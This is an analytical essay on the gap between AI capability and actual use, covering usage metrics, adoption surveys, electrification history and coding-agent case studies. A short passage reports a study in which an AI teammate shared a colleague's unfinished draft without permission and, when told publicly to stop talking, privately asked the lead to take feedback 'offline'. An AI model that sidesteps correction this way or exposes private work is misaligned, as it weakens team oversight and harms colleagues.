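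OpenAI's own staff use 15 times as much as the typical subscriber, and more than 5 times as much per message. This compares the average employee with the median user. If "average" means the mean, the comparison exaggerates the difference, because a few very heavy users pull a mean up. If subscribers' usage follows a log-normal curve, a lopsided shape that often fits this kind of data, and the 95th percentile is 7 times the median, then the mean is about twice the median. Mean usage among staff would then be 7 to 8 times the mean among subscribers. However, OpenAI calls the figure of 15 conservative because it leaves out Codex and the other tools that its engineers mostly use.

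Among more than 70 countries, the leading ones use 3 times as many reasoning tokens per person as the lagging ones. Pakistan, Morocco and Vietnam have the highest averages, ahead of many richer countries. OpenAI's method note gives a likely reason. A $20 subscription is a larger share of income in a poor country, so the people who subscribe there may be unusually keen. A country could therefore rank higher because its casual users can't afford the plan.

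These ratios compare users with each other, so they don't measure how far anyone is from what the tool can do. Suppose the typical user is at 1 on some scale, the heavy user is at 7, and the tool could usefully take people to 10. If a new model raises that limit to 100 and nobody changes their habits, the typical user's distance from the limit grows from 9 to 99, but the ratio between the heavy and typical user is still 7.

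The token count can also change when use doesn't. If OpenAI trained a model that reached the same answers with half as many reasoning tokens, everyone's measured "thinking capabilities" would halve. A user who has to ask a badly worded question three times also uses more tokens than one who words it clearly the first time.

OpenAI concedes in a footnote that the measure is an imperfect proxy, and contrasts it with tests that it says do capture the ceiling of AI tools. One of these is GDPval, OpenAI's set of 1,320 work tasks from 44 occupations. GPT-5.2 did about 70% of them to the standard of an industry expert. OpenAI didn't compare that 70% with the share of such tasks that people hand to ChatGPT, although its definition of the overhang in this report calls for that comparison.

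The figures for company accounts come closer to measuring unused ability, because they show whether people use tools they already have. Of the paying ChatGPT Enterprise users active in a given month, 19% had never used data analysis, 14% had never used reasoning and 12% had never used search. heise online's *OpenAI is concerned about the gap between AI capabilities and applications* objects that some of the 19% may have no data to analyse. Others may analyse it elsewhere. The trade publication TechInformed points out that OpenAI's records of Enterprise use miss rival AI systems, in-house tools and personal accounts. The 19% also leaves out anyone who tried data analysis once and then forgot about it. As an estimate of unused ability, it could be too high or too low, and OpenAI published nothing that would show which.

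OpenAI also cites a survey of 9,000 workers at almost 100 companies, in which people who used more of the advanced features reported saving more time. According to heise online, OpenAI's figures don't establish that heavier use causes higher productivity. People whose jobs suit AI would use more features and save more time, so getting everyone else to use the same features might save very little.

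According to heise online, OpenAI would benefit most from the extra use it recommends. Subscriptions don't cover its costs, and firms and governments that depended on it would have a reason to keep it from failing. On a flat monthly fee, though, heavier users cost OpenAI more. It earns more when people move to more expensive plans or organisations sign contracts, and much of the report lists programmes and partnerships that OpenAI offers to governments. This commercial interest doesn't make the figures false, but it helps explain why a comparison between customers appears under the heading of what AI can do.

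### Tasks AI could do and tasks people give it

A better method is to list the tasks AI could do and look for them in records of what people use it for. Anthropic did this in March 2026 in a study of AI and jobs:

1. Take the tasks that make up about 800 American occupations, from a database called O*NET.
2. Give each task a feasibility score, using a 2023 study by Eloundou and colleagues. A task gets 1 if a language model alone could make it at least twice as fast, 0.5 if that would take extra software, and 0 otherwise.
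3. Look for each feasible task in the work people do with Claude. A task that turns up often enough counts as covered, with full weight where Claude does it automatically and half weight where it assists a person.
4. Average the results over each occupation by the time workers spend on each task, then over groups of occupations by the number of workers.

Computer and mathematical occupations have a feasibility score of 94% and coverage of 33%. Office and administrative work has a feasibility score of 90%. Computer programmers have the highest coverage of any occupation, at 75%, and data entry keyers are at 67%. About 30% of workers, including cooks and lifeguards, are in occupations with no coverage.

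The 61-point difference between 94 and 33 doesn't measure unused ability, because step 3 gives assistance half weight. If every programmer used Claude as an assistant on every feasible task and worked twice as fast, coverage would be only about 47%, and the chart would still show a gap of 47 points with nothing left unused. The half weight makes sense for Anthropic's purpose, which was to find jobs that AI might displace, but it makes coverage a poor measure of the use gap.

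Other choices bias the estimated gap in both directions. The records cover only Claude, so a task that people do with ChatGPT can appear to be done without AI, which overstates the gap. But once a task passes the threshold, it counts as covered for everyone in the occupation, including workers who have never used an AI tool, which understates the gap. The feasibility scores date from early 2023, when models could do much less than now.

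People also have good reasons not to hand some tasks to a model. The 2023 study gave the top score to authorising drug refills and passing prescription information to pharmacies, but Anthropic had never seen Claude do this. Anthropic lists legal limits, missing software, the need for a person to verify the work, and limitations of the model among the possible causes of such cases. If the cause is a limitation of the model, the ability isn't there. Anthropic doesn't divide the 61 points among the causes, so we can't tell from its study how much of the gap more willing users could close.

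A survey avoids some of the problems with usage records. In *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) showed American workers the ten most important tasks in their occupation and asked which ones they regularly did, and which of those they used AI for. According to a summary of the paper, at least a fifth of workers use AI in more than 80% of occupations and for over 40% of tasks. At least half of workers use it in 40% of occupations, but for fewer than 3% of tasks.

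For nearly every task, then, most people who do it don't use AI for it, while some people doing very similar work do. This is more direct evidence of a use gap than any ratio of tokens. But it doesn't show that the non-users would benefit from using AI, because tasks with the same description can be quite different from person to person.

Bick and colleagues also tested how well scores of AI's potential to do tasks predict what workers use it for. The scores explain between 7% and 44% of the variation in use across tasks, depending on which score is used. Clerical work tends to have high scores and low use, possibly because of privacy rules, compliance requirements or workers' modest technical skills. Where use is higher than the scores predict, workers tend to have a lot of freedom in how they do their jobs. This favours the view that lack of permission and weak incentives prevent a good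 deal of use that the models could already support.

They are sceptical of measures built from chat records and think Anthropic's are probably inaccurate. A program that sorts chats into tasks has the text of the conversation but usually not the user's occupation, so a lawyer polishing a contract and a scientist polishing a paper both look like people editing documents. More than 15% of the ChatGPT conversations in one dataset were put in that category, though only 2.4% of workers are in occupations that list it as a task. Too many chats are also classified as designing computer systems. If the same thing happens in Anthropic's data, the 33% for computer work may be too high and the shares for other work too low.

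Even a perfect count of the tasks AI could do would include some that aren't worth giving it. Robots are an extreme case. Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026) estimates that robots can perform three-quarters of physical tasks in the United States, mostly in limited settings, but are cheap enough to compete with people on only 0.3% of job tasks. If prices keep falling as they have, that share will take 40 years to reach 10%. Language models are much cheaper than robots, so price rules out fewer of the tasks they can do, but paying people to check their work can still be expensive.

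### Mollick's case that people barely use current models

In *The Overhang*, Mollick (September 2026) defines the capability overhang as the gap between what models can do and "what almost anyone is doing with them". He argues that debates about future AI distract people from how little they do with the AI they have. He thinks GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 are already good enough to transform large parts of the economy, and can reliably do weeks of human work if someone guides them and gives them suitable software.

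He had GPT-6 Astra turn Zork, a text adventure from 1977, into a 3D action game. He had Fable 5.1 reconstruct the novelist Umberto Eco's library from videos, photographs of the bookcases and two catalogues. It placed about 5,000 identifiable books among 27,000 shelf slots and marked each one as certain, a guess or unknown. When he asked GPT-6 Astra for a trailer for his forthcoming book, it took 45 minutes to build an animated scene in Blender, a complicated 3D modelling program, and add a script, voices and music. He hadn't known that it could use Blender. He made all of this with a fraction of what his subscription allows.

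The examples show abilities that few people are using. The Blender example shows one that even a close observer hadn't discovered, so it fits Clark's kind of overhang as well as Scott's. The examples are weaker evidence about the economy. Mistakes in a fan-made game do no harm, and he admits that the results have many flaws. Nobody was going to pay for weeks of work on Eco's shelves, so the value of the time saved is hard to judge.

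He also says that the projects depended on him, because he chose them and knew enough about Zork, Eco and his own book to see where the AI had gone wrong. He concludes that people get much more from AI when they bring expertise, taste and initiative to it. If so, the same model is less useful to someone who can't spot its errors. The gap is then larger for an expert than for a beginner, and giving everyone a subscription wouldn't close it.

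Workplace evidence gives him some support. Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026), in *The AI expectations gap*, asked people how long tasks that suit AI take with its help. Among American adults who use AI at work, 26% said a quarter of the usual time or less, compared with 59% of Anthropic's staff. More skilled use may explain the difference, but Anthropic's staff also do work that suits AI unusually well. They may have had access to unreleased models too, in which case part of the difference is a release gap.

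Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) draws on interviews at 58 companies that use Claude. Interviewees said the most valuable uses often involved reorganising roles and workplaces around Claude. If they are right, a firm that has only bought the software would be missing most of the benefit. The interviews can't show how common such benefits are, because the companies were all Anthropic's customers.

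The largest estimates are the least rigorous. Executives at firms that have adopted AI aggressively keep telling Mollick that a few teams of two or three people have become ten to a hundred times more productive than they were a year ago. The teams' colleagues presumably have access to much the same tools, so if the figures are roughly right, the use gap within a single company can be enormous. But nobody appears to have measured these gains, and the teams may have picked the projects that suit AI best.

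### The objection that the ability isn't there

In December 2025 the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel rejected slow adoption as an explanation for AI's modest economic role outside coding. "I think this is cope," he wrote in *Why I'm moderately bearish in the short term*. He argued that the models lacked the abilities that broad economic value requires. Models have improved a great deal since, so his conclusion about 2025 may no longer hold, but the form of his argument is still sound because a model can score high on tests without being very useful. In that case, part of the apparent gap between its ability and its use isn't real.

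Some arithmetic shows how. A job takes a person H hours by hand. With AI, the person spends s hours briefing it and checking the result, and the result is good enough with probability p. If it isn't, the person does the job by hand after all. The expected time is

s + (1 − p)H,

so AI saves time only if s is less than pH.

Suppose a job takes a person 8 hours, and a model gets 90% of such jobs right, with the person redoing the rest. If briefing the model and checking its work take 1 hour, the expected time is 1.8 hours, and the person works more than four times as fast. If they take 5 hours, because the checker has to go back through the invoices, the expected time is 5.8 hours and the person works only 1.4 times as fast, which is below the twice-as-fast standard in the 2023 feasibility scores. The model's test score is 90% in both cases. If the model got only half of these jobs right, with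 the same 5 hours of briefing and checking, the expected time would be 9 hours, which is longer than doing the job without it.

That assumes the checker catches every failure. Suppose a fifth of them slip through, which is 2% of all jobs, and each costs 100 hours to put right later. This adds 2 hours to the average job, and the speed-up in the good case falls from more than four to about two. (People make mistakes by hand as well, so a fair comparison counts only the extra ones.)

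Checking is a constraint even at a company that has arranged its work around AI. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues report in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (2026) that by August, interactive AI agents worked six hours for every hour employees worked. Reading everything their agents produced would take even non-technical employees half the working week, and all of it if the agents' output doubled. Instead of reading it all, employees build tools that show them what the agents are doing, and monitor those tools.

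But the same study is evidence against the strong version of the objection. Wilmers and colleagues followed the same employees over time and found that their output rose as they took up new AI tools, although checking limited the gain. The company produced more code per person and closed more sales per salesperson.

Errors matter more in some kinds of work than in others. Cherny, who had publicly called coding solved, told Platformer that he meant the kind of coding he does, on fairly new and simple programs. He said it isn't solved for customers with very large and complicated code, such as NASA, because the model still makes mistakes. OpenAI made a related concession about office work in a later report on people who use ChatGPT for tasks outside their own role, writing that "specialists remain critical for expert-level judgment and review", as quoted by TechInformed. For example, a marketing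 manager who quickly drafts a contract with ChatGPT may still need a lawyer to spend hours on it.

Missing context is harder to put into a formula. Mollick describes a study in which Google researchers placed an AI teammate on more than 20 real teams for five months, with its own account and the access a colleague would have. It did a lot of useful work, but it also contacted senior people about minor problems. When somebody casually asked how a poster was coming along, it posted a link to an unfinished draft that the owner hadn't wanted anyone to see. When an engineering lead told it in a team channel to stop talking, it privately asked the lead to take such feedback "offline".

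Somebody could have written down a rule about drafts, and better products will no doubt supply some of this context. But Mollick thinks the deeper problem is that models are bad at weighing unstated social rules. To that extent, the models lack the ability, and scores from tests in which one user sets one clear task overstate what a model can do in a team.

His tiny teams fit both sides of the argument. Two or three people can keep the context in their heads and check each other's results, so they get close to what the model can do. But their work then goes to the legal, marketing and sales departments. Suppose a project used to take six weeks to build and four to approve. Building it ten times faster cuts the total from 10 weeks to 4.6, and building it a hundred times faster cuts it to a little over 4. As long as approval takes four weeks, the use gap may be tenfold or more for the builders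 but is only about two and a half times for the company.

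## Measuring how long adoption takes

A use gap is measured at one moment. Measuring how long people take to close it requires choosing a start and an end point. The start could be when someone invents the technology, when a company releases a product, or when ordinary users can afford it. The end could be the first use, use by half of firms, daily use, or the point when economists can see an effect on output. Each combination gives a different diffusion lag, and the lags can differ by decades.

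### Electrification took 20, 40 or 90 years

The economic historian Paul David made factory electrification the standard example of slow adoption in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), a paper on why computers had done so little for productivity. Michael Faraday showed in 1831 how to generate electricity with a magnet, and Thomas Edison opened his first central generating stations in 1882. In 1899 electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories. Their share reached half around 1920, and factory productivity rose noticeably soon afterwards.

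| Clock starts | Clock stops | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Faraday's discovery, 1831 | Half of factory power, about 1920 | About 90 years |
| Edison's stations, 1882 | Half of factory power, about 1920 | Just under 40 years |
| Edison's stations, 1882 | Visible gain in productivity, early 1920s | About 40 years |
| Nearly 5% of factory power, 1899 | Half of factory power, about 1920 | About 20 years |

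All four rows describe the same motors in the same factories, so a comparison of AI with electricity must use equivalent starting points for both. ChatGPT's release in November 2022 is roughly comparable to the opening of Edison's stations. If electricity is instead dated from Faraday's work, the equivalent for AI is the first neural networks, which researchers built in the 1950s, and AI has already taken about 70 years.

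*An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) estimated adoption lags for 15 technologies in 166 countries. On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention, and newer technologies spread faster. The lag runs from a technology's invention to its first use in a country, however few people there have it. Measured from ChatGPT's release to first use, the lag for chatbots was close to zero in much of the world. The 45-year average shows that delays can be long, but it isn't a forecast of when most firms will depend on AI.

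### What the late-2026 surveys measure

Three figures often appear together in late 2026: 25% of American businesses use AI, 16% of employees use it daily, and 37% of companies report some effect on operating profit. They can't be points on one adoption curve, because AI can't affect profit at 37% of companies if only 25% use it.

The 25% figure comes from the Census Bureau's survey of businesses. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) cites it from a Goldman Sachs note. The bureau asks whether a business used AI in any of its functions in the last two weeks. A single use is enough for a business to be counted, and a two-person garage counts as much as a bank.

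Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports the 16% figure for August. Gallup asks a random sample of employed adults about their own work, so it counts people.

The 37% figure comes from *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), a global McKinsey survey of 1,719 people conducted in May and June. It is the share of respondents, not of companies, who credit AI with at least some of their organisation's earnings before interest and tax. More than a third of respondents work for organisations with revenues of $1 billion or more. Nearly nine in ten say their organisation regularly uses AI, compared with the Census Bureau's figure of one in four, so McKinsey surveyed a very different group.

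Surveys of AI adoption in the same country can produce very different figures. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) compares three from late 2025. In the Census data, 18% of firms had adopted AI. In a survey of individuals, 41% of workers used generative AI at work. In a survey of executives, 78% of workers were at firms that had adopted AI.

Part of the difference comes from weighting. Suppose 99 firms have 5 employees each and one firm has 505. If only the big firm uses AI, and a fifth of its staff use it, then 1% of firms use AI, about half of all employees work at a firm that uses it, and about 10% of employees use it themselves. American jobs are also concentrated in large firms, with 56% of jobs at the 0.9% of firms that have 250 or more employees.

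Allen thinks most of the spread probably comes from who answers and how researchers weight the answers. But *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* gives an employment-weighted Census figure of 32% for about the same months, still far below 78%. It's also below the 41% of workers who said they used generative AI themselves. That is odd, because anyone who uses AI at work works somewhere that AI is in use. Presumably some Census respondents don't know what their colleagues are doing, or don't think it counts. Allen notes that about a tenth of respondents answered "do not know", and that some may take the question to be about substantial use only.

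The wording of the survey question also affects measured adoption. Until November 2025, the Census Bureau asked only about AI used in "producing goods or services". On that question, adoption rose by 3.9 percentage points in a year, to a little under 10%. A few weeks after the Bureau widened the question to any business function, the figure was 18%. At the old rate of growth, an increase of that size would have taken about two years.

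The figures since then are comparable with each other. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) puts use at between 17% and 20% from December to early May, and it has now reached 25%. If it keeps adding 7 points a year, half of businesses will use AI by mid-2030. If it keeps growing by the same percentage each year, they will get there in early 2029. Either way, the lag from ChatGPT's release to use by half of businesses would be between six and eight years. (Both are crude extrapolations. Growth among the smallest firms has already slowed, and most firms are small.)

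Gallup has asked employees about several levels of use, so its surveys show how far one end point trails another. The earlier rows come from Kemp's *AI Use at Work Rises* and *Rising AI Adoption Spurs Workforce Changes*.

| Share of US employees who use AI at work | Daily | A few times a week or more | A few times a year or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second quarter of 2025 | 8% | 19% | 40% |
| August 2025 | 10% | 23% | 45% |
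| February 2026 | 13% | 28% | 50% |
| August 2026 | 16% | 32% | 53% |

Half of employees were using AI at least occasionally a little over three years after ChatGPT came out. Frequent use is more than a year behind occasional use. In August 2026 it was still below the level occasional use had reached in the second quarter of 2025. Daily use is more than a year behind frequent use by the same measure. Growth in occasional use has begun to slow, but daily use has doubled in little more than a year. A writer could honestly use this table to show either that adoption is levelling off or that it's speeding up.

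Profit is an odd endpoint for measuring how long adoption takes. If every accounting firm uses AI to cut its costs by a fifth and competition forces them all to cut their prices, clients gain a lot and profits hardly move. The 37% could stay flat for years while use and output rose, so it can't be read as progress towards 100%. It was flat between 2025 and 2026, although the share of AI-using organisations scaling the technology across the business rose from 38% to 44%.

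Companies now predict their own use of AI fairly well, but they are still bad at predicting its effects. TechInformed describes a US government study that compared firms' expectations with what they reported six months later. In late 2025 just over 20% expected to be using AI, and just over 21% were. But in McKinsey's 2025 survey, 32% of respondents whose organisations used AI expected it to shrink their workforce within a year. A year later, only 14% reported that it had.

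### What causes the delay

Adoption takes time partly because users have to learn how to use the technology. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, note that almost a year after ChatGPT first offered reasoning models, fewer than 1% of its users chose one on any given day. GPT-5 then came with software that chose the model automatically, and use of reasoning rose dramatically. Most users had apparently never learned when to switch models, and OpenAI removed the need to. A developer can shorten this kind of lag in a day, but it can't as quickly teach an accountant which of a model's entries to distrust.

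Reorganising work takes longer, as the factories David studied show. A steam-powered factory had one big engine that turned a long overhead shaft, with belts running down to each machine. Owners who replaced the engine with an electric motor but kept the shaft gained little. The large gains came when each machine had its own motor and owners could arrange the machines in the order of the work. That often required a new building, and an owner whose old factory was still sound had good reason not to build one.

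The evidence on reorganising around AI is suggestive but weaker. Nearly three-quarters of McKinsey's "high performers" have fundamentally redesigned workflows, a far larger share than of other respondents. Tinkoff and colleagues define high performers partly by the share of profit they credit to AI, so the redesign may have caused the profit, or the firms best suited to AI may have had more reason to redesign. Gallup found that 65% of employees at organisations that have brought in AI say it has helped their productivity, but only 14% strongly agree that it has transformed how work gets done there.

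Redesign also costs money that national statistics mostly leave out, as Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson describe in *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021). Suppose a firm of 100 accountants takes 10 of them off client work for a year to rebuild the month-end close. Its measured output falls by 10%, because the statistics don't count the unfinished process as output. The next year the same 100 people do the work of 120. Measured productivity goes from 100 to 90 to 120, which is too low while the firm is investing and too high afterwards. If the lag is measured up to a visible gain in productivity, it includes the whole investment period.

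The theory makes weak results hard to interpret. At the bottom of the J-curve, a firm that is investing wisely looks the same as one that is wasting its money, so a flat profit figure in 2026 could come from either.

Regulation greatly delays some uses of AI. Self-driving cars took over two decades to develop. *AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) attributes this to safety, because developers needed experience on real roads to improve the cars but could only expand the driving gradually. But finance is also heavily regulated, and 29% of its employees use AI daily, more than in any industry except technology. In medicine, most doctors in an American survey used AI, for instance to transcribe notes, but only about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. Rules and the risk of lawsuits seem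 to hold back particular tasks while the rest of the profession continues to adopt AI.

Brookings' *The last mile problem in AI* estimates the cost of fitting computer vision, software that interprets images, to specific tasks. The researchers listed 414 tasks that such software could help replace, asked people who do them how accurate a system would need to be, and compared the cost of building it with the wages it would save.

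One example is a bakery with five bakers, each paid $48,000 a year. Checking the quality of food takes about 6% of a baker's time, so a vision system that did it perfectly would save about $14,000 a year, far less than the system would cost. A large industrial bakery could spread the same cost over many more bakers. Across the economy, the tasks for which a vision system was worth buying accounted for only 23% of the pay that goes to vision tasks. If a supplier built one system for a whole industry and sold it as a service at competitive prices, that share could rise to 88%.

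The delay here therefore depends heavily on who pays to adapt the system. The 23% figure doesn't apply to language models, which can do many office tasks from plain English instructions, without training on the firm's own data. But connecting one to a company's ledger and permissions still costs money, and a small firm has fewer hours of work to spread that cost over.

### When waiting makes sense

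A small bakery can reasonably leave its quality checks to its bakers, and some firms that could profit from AI today would still do better to wait.

Suppose connecting an AI bookkeeping tool to a firm's systems costs $60,000 today and would save $2,000 a month. The firm expects the next generation of tools to cut the connection cost to $20,000 in a year. If it waits, it gives up $24,000 in savings but pays $40,000 less, so it comes out $16,000 ahead. In general, waiting saves money if the expected fall in the connection cost is larger than the savings lost in the meantime.

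If the cost falls by the same factor the following year, to about $6,700, waiting again would save only $13,300 and lose another $24,000. The firm should therefore adopt after one year. Expected progress can justify a limited delay, so faster progress can lengthen the lag for a while. The simple formula connecting gaps and lags leaves out this effect because it treats the lag as fixed.

The case for waiting is weaker when the set-up cost is small, as with a monthly chatbot subscription. It's also weaker when early users learn things that still apply to the next model, such as which tasks to give it and how to check the results.

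Another good reason to hold back is that AI output can take a lot of work to check. *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2026) cites a dataset of open-source programmers who let researchers log their work with coding agents. Only 44% of the code the agents wrote survived into the programmers' saved changes. Changes the agents made with little supervision introduced security flaws at nine times the rate of changes by people alone. The programmers volunteered, so they may not be typical, but a company without anyone who can review such code has a sound reason not to ship it.

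An adoption survey can't separate these firms from ones that have simply never thought about AI. All of them count as non-users.

### Does diffusion limit how fast AI can change the world?

Narayanan and Kapoor think it does, and expect AI to transform the economy over decades. Their argument is easy to mistake for a claim that AI progress will stall. In fact they say it would hold however fast the models improved:

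1. Better models change the economy only after companies have built products on them, people have adopted the products and organisations have adapted.
2. Where mistakes are costly, developers learn what works from real use, and they can't expand that use faster than safety allows.
3. Much of what an organisation knows is not written down, so each industry, and sometimes each firm, has to do its own experimenting.
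4. These limits lie outside the technology. A model that redesigned itself overnight would still have to wait for a drug trial, a change in the law or a client's consent.

The argument depends mostly on its fourth step. If that step is right, the economy would change much more slowly than an AI that rapidly improved itself. A Citadel Securities article, quoted in *Recursive technology, non-recursive adoption, and Schumpeterian displacement* (2026), makes the same point that technology isn't adopted faster just because it can improve itself.

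One objection is that nobody has to rebuild a factory to use a chatbot. About 40% of American adults had used generative AI within two years of the first mass-market product, while personal computers took three years to reach 20%. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that PCs were expensive and that most people used generative AI only occasionally, for an estimated 0.5% to 3.5% of all work hours. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a response to their essay, calls this a twisted choice of measure. The disagreement seems to be more about what counts as adoption. People who think AI is spreading at record speed measure the time until first use, while Narayanan and Kapoor measure the time until work has changed, so both can be right about the same country at the same time.

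A more interesting reply is that AI can help with its own adoption, and it already reduces some causes of delay. In Tinkoff and colleagues' survey, 32% of respondents said their organisations had decided against buying some software because they could build it themselves with coding agents. The same agents can write the connection between a model and a ledger, which should lower the set-up cost that puts off small firms. People can also learn to use a model by asking it for help. New firms may avoid the reorganisation altogether because they have no existing processes, such as a month-end close, to rearrange, and the studies Allen cites find that younger firms are active users of AI.

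AI seems less likely to remove a legal duty for a named person to sign the accounts, or a client's reluctance to share data. How much AI can speed up adoption therefore depends on what is holding back a particular use, and no survey measures that well.

In their 2025 guide, Narayanan and Kapoor conceded that instant access to new models had probably made diffusion "slightly faster", but insisted that "deployment is not diffusion". They added in a footnote that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, meaning that it keeps improving its own design.

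In June 2026 they turned to software engineering, where they accept that adoption has been exceptionally fast and regulation is light. They cite a study of 100,000 developers in which coding agents led to eight times as many lines of code but only 30% more releases of finished software. They explain the difference by dividing the work into deciding what to build, building it, and checking and taking responsibility for the result. AI has sped up the building, but people still do most of the rest.

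A little arithmetic shows how strong a limit that could be. Suppose writing code takes a fraction c of the work on a release, and agents do that part eight times as fast. The time per release falls to 1 − c + c/8 of what it was. For releases to rise by 30%, the time has to fall to 1/1.3, or about 0.77, which makes c about 0.26. That is within the range of 9% to 61% that earlier studies found for the share of developers' time spent coding. If c is 0.26, even instant coding would raise releases by only about 36%, so agents have already delivered most of what they can through faster coding alone. (Eight times as much code isn't quite the same as coding eight times as fast, because agents may write more lines than they need.)

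The limit holds only while deciding and checking take as long as before. Narayanan and Kapoor expect that they will, because a decision that is easy to delegate no longer gives a firm an advantage, and people move on to harder ones. They also wrote in June that AI was too unreliable for teams to ship important code that they hadn't fully tested and understood. Models have improved since, and employees at Anthropic already rely partly on monitoring tools because they can't read everything their agents produce. If customers, insurers and courts came to accept that kind of checking, the delay could shrink quickly. Narayanan and Kapoor would prefer that they not accept it, and argue that societies can use law and professional norms to keep people accountable.

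## Judging whether a gap can close suddenly

A firm that needs years to reorganise around AI can have a very large use gap throughout, and the size of the gap doesn't make it more likely to close next month. Anyone who predicts that a gap will close suddenly has to explain what keeps it open and why that obstacle could disappear quickly.

### An eightfold gap at four speeds

Suppose people could usefully give AI eight times as much work as they do now. To close that gap, the amount of work they give it would have to double three times, which could take a week or fifteen years.

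| Time to close | Each doubling takes | Growth at a yearly rate |
|---|---|---|
| One week | 2.3 days | About 10^47-fold, which is meaningless |
| Six months | 2 months | 64-fold |
| Two years | 8 months | 2.8-fold |
| Fifteen years | 5 years | 15% |

(Six months gives 64-fold because two such periods fit into a year, and 8 × 8 = 64.)

Someone who says only that there is an eightfold overhang hasn't said how fast the gap would close. Closing it in a week would be a shock, because no one would have time to retrain or write a rule. Six months would still be extraordinarily fast, but a company could hire people and a regulator could issue emergency guidance. If the gap closed at 15% a year, hardly anyone would call it a jump.

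The table's figures hold only if ability stays constant while use catches up. If ability instead keeps doubling every 131 days, as METR's time horizon has since 2023, use would have to grow about 21-fold to catch up in six months. If use grew 15% a year, the gap would keep widening.

### Four tests

1. **Can one actor close it?** A developer can release a model on its own authority, but nobody can decide on behalf of every accountant to trust it.
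2. **Does one event trigger it for everyone?** If each firm starts on its own date, the total rises gradually even when each firm changes overnight.
3. **Must slow steps come first?** A data centre takes time to build, and so does a set of tests that can tell whether a program works.
4. **Does closing it remove the last bottleneck before effects appear?** A team that builds ten times faster may still have to wait weeks for approval.

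A gap can close suddenly if a single actor or event can close it without any slow step. The effects of closing it can be sudden too only if nothing else delays them. The speeds in the table are rough judgements.

| Gap | One actor? | One event for everyone? | Slow steps first? | Last bottleneck? | Plausible speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running more copies | Yes, a developer with the chips | No, each developer has its own chips | Few, apart from taking chips away from customers | Mainly for work inside the developer | Days to weeks |
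| Scaling up training | Partly, a few-fold on its own site | Only if a legal cap ends | Months of training, often construction too | No, the model still has to reach users | Months to years |
| Elicitation | Yes, anyone with access to the model | If somebody publishes the method or builds it into a product | Few for prompts, some engineering for scaffolds | For work that one person can do and check | Days to months |
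| Release | Yes, the developer | Yes, the release itself | Safety tests and filters | Only where products and willing users are waiting | A day, once the developer is ready |
| Products | For one kind of work at a time | A launch, for that product's users | Engineering, and connections to old systems | Where users want it and can check its work | Weeks to years |
| Use | Only the actor's own use | Rarely | Yes for firms, hardly any for individuals | Often, but checking and approval may remain | Weeks for a person, years for an economy |

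The first row is the one that the "late is sharp" argument from 2010 depends on.

A release gap can also reopen as fast as it closed. Willison (2026), in *Three LLM inflection points in twelve months*, recalls that the public had Claude Fable 5 for three days in June before the US government put it under export controls. Each change required a decision by one organisation and no action by users.

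The use gap looks the hardest to close suddenly, but Ben Thompson argues in *Agents Over Bubbles* (Stratechery, 2026) that a few people can produce large economic effects because one person can now direct many agents. A survey could then show almost no change in the share of people using agents even as the amount of work the agents did rose sharply. His argument seems right for software, which a few people can write for everybody else, but less convincing for work that needs the agreement of each client or patient.

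### Coding agents after November 2025

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 on 24 November 2025, nine months after introducing Claude Code. Within weeks, many programmers who had found coding agents too unreliable were using them for everyday work. They had a new model, possibly a better scaffold, and time over the holidays to learn new habits. Commentators disagree about which mattered most.

Thompson credits the scaffold. He notes that Opus 4.5 got little attention at release and that Claude Code seemed to become far more capable only in December. In Interconnects' *Claude Code Hits Different*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert also noticed a delay of at least a few weeks and suspected a small product change, though he left open whether the gains were real or perceived. If they are right, this was an elicitation gap, because the model already had the ability at release and a software update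 brought it out.

Willison credits the model. Before Opus 4.5, he hardly used Claude Code for daily work because he had to correct it so often. With Opus 4.5, the default result was generally right. In *2026 in LLMs (so far)*, Willison (2026) describes the new models as incremental improvements and says that every so often such an improvement "crosses an invisible line where something that didn't really work starts working".

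On long tasks, a small gain in reliability can turn an agent that usually fails into one that usually succeeds. Suppose an agent has to get 100 steps right in a row and can't repair its mistakes. If it gets each step right 99% of the time, it finishes 37% of tasks. At 99.7% per step, it finishes 74%. Use can jump soon after such a gain, even though nobody had been neglecting an ability the agent already had.

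The evidence favours the model. A change to Claude Code can't explain why OpenAI's agent, Codex, became reliably useful at about the same time, with new models of its own. Thompson has also become less sure how much the AI companies' own harnesses matter, as he wrote in *Frontier Overhangs* (2026) after building one himself. A proper test would run the old and new models in both the November and December versions of Claude Code, on the same tasks and with the same budget.

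Habit could explain the delay without any product change. Willison says he and a lot of other people spent December tinkering with the new tools and were ready by January to use them for real work. *November Inflection* (2026) also mentions the Christmas break, when busy people had time to try them. Most likely, new ability arrived in November, and a use gap then opened and closed within a couple of months. It could close that quickly because the product already existed and a programmer could try it without asking anyone. An agent can also run its own code to see whether it works, so checking wasn't much of a bottleneck for someone working alone. Checking was still a bottleneck for whole companies, where eight times as much code led to only 30% more releases.

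### Historical ciphers in September 2026

Satoshi Tomokiyo, a Japanese patent engineer, keeps an online list of unsolved historical ciphers. He said that people using AI had cracked most of them since mid-September, according to The Straits Times' *‘Mixed feelings’: AI cracks centuries-old ciphers* (2026), an AFP story from 16 October.

One case that appears to be an overhang is Carter Church's use of GPT-6 Astra to break a coded letter written to one of Napoleon's generals in 1809. Church, an AI engineer, broke it in six hours and needed to know very little about code-breaking. He says the traditional methods work but take so much labour that historians leave many ciphers alone.

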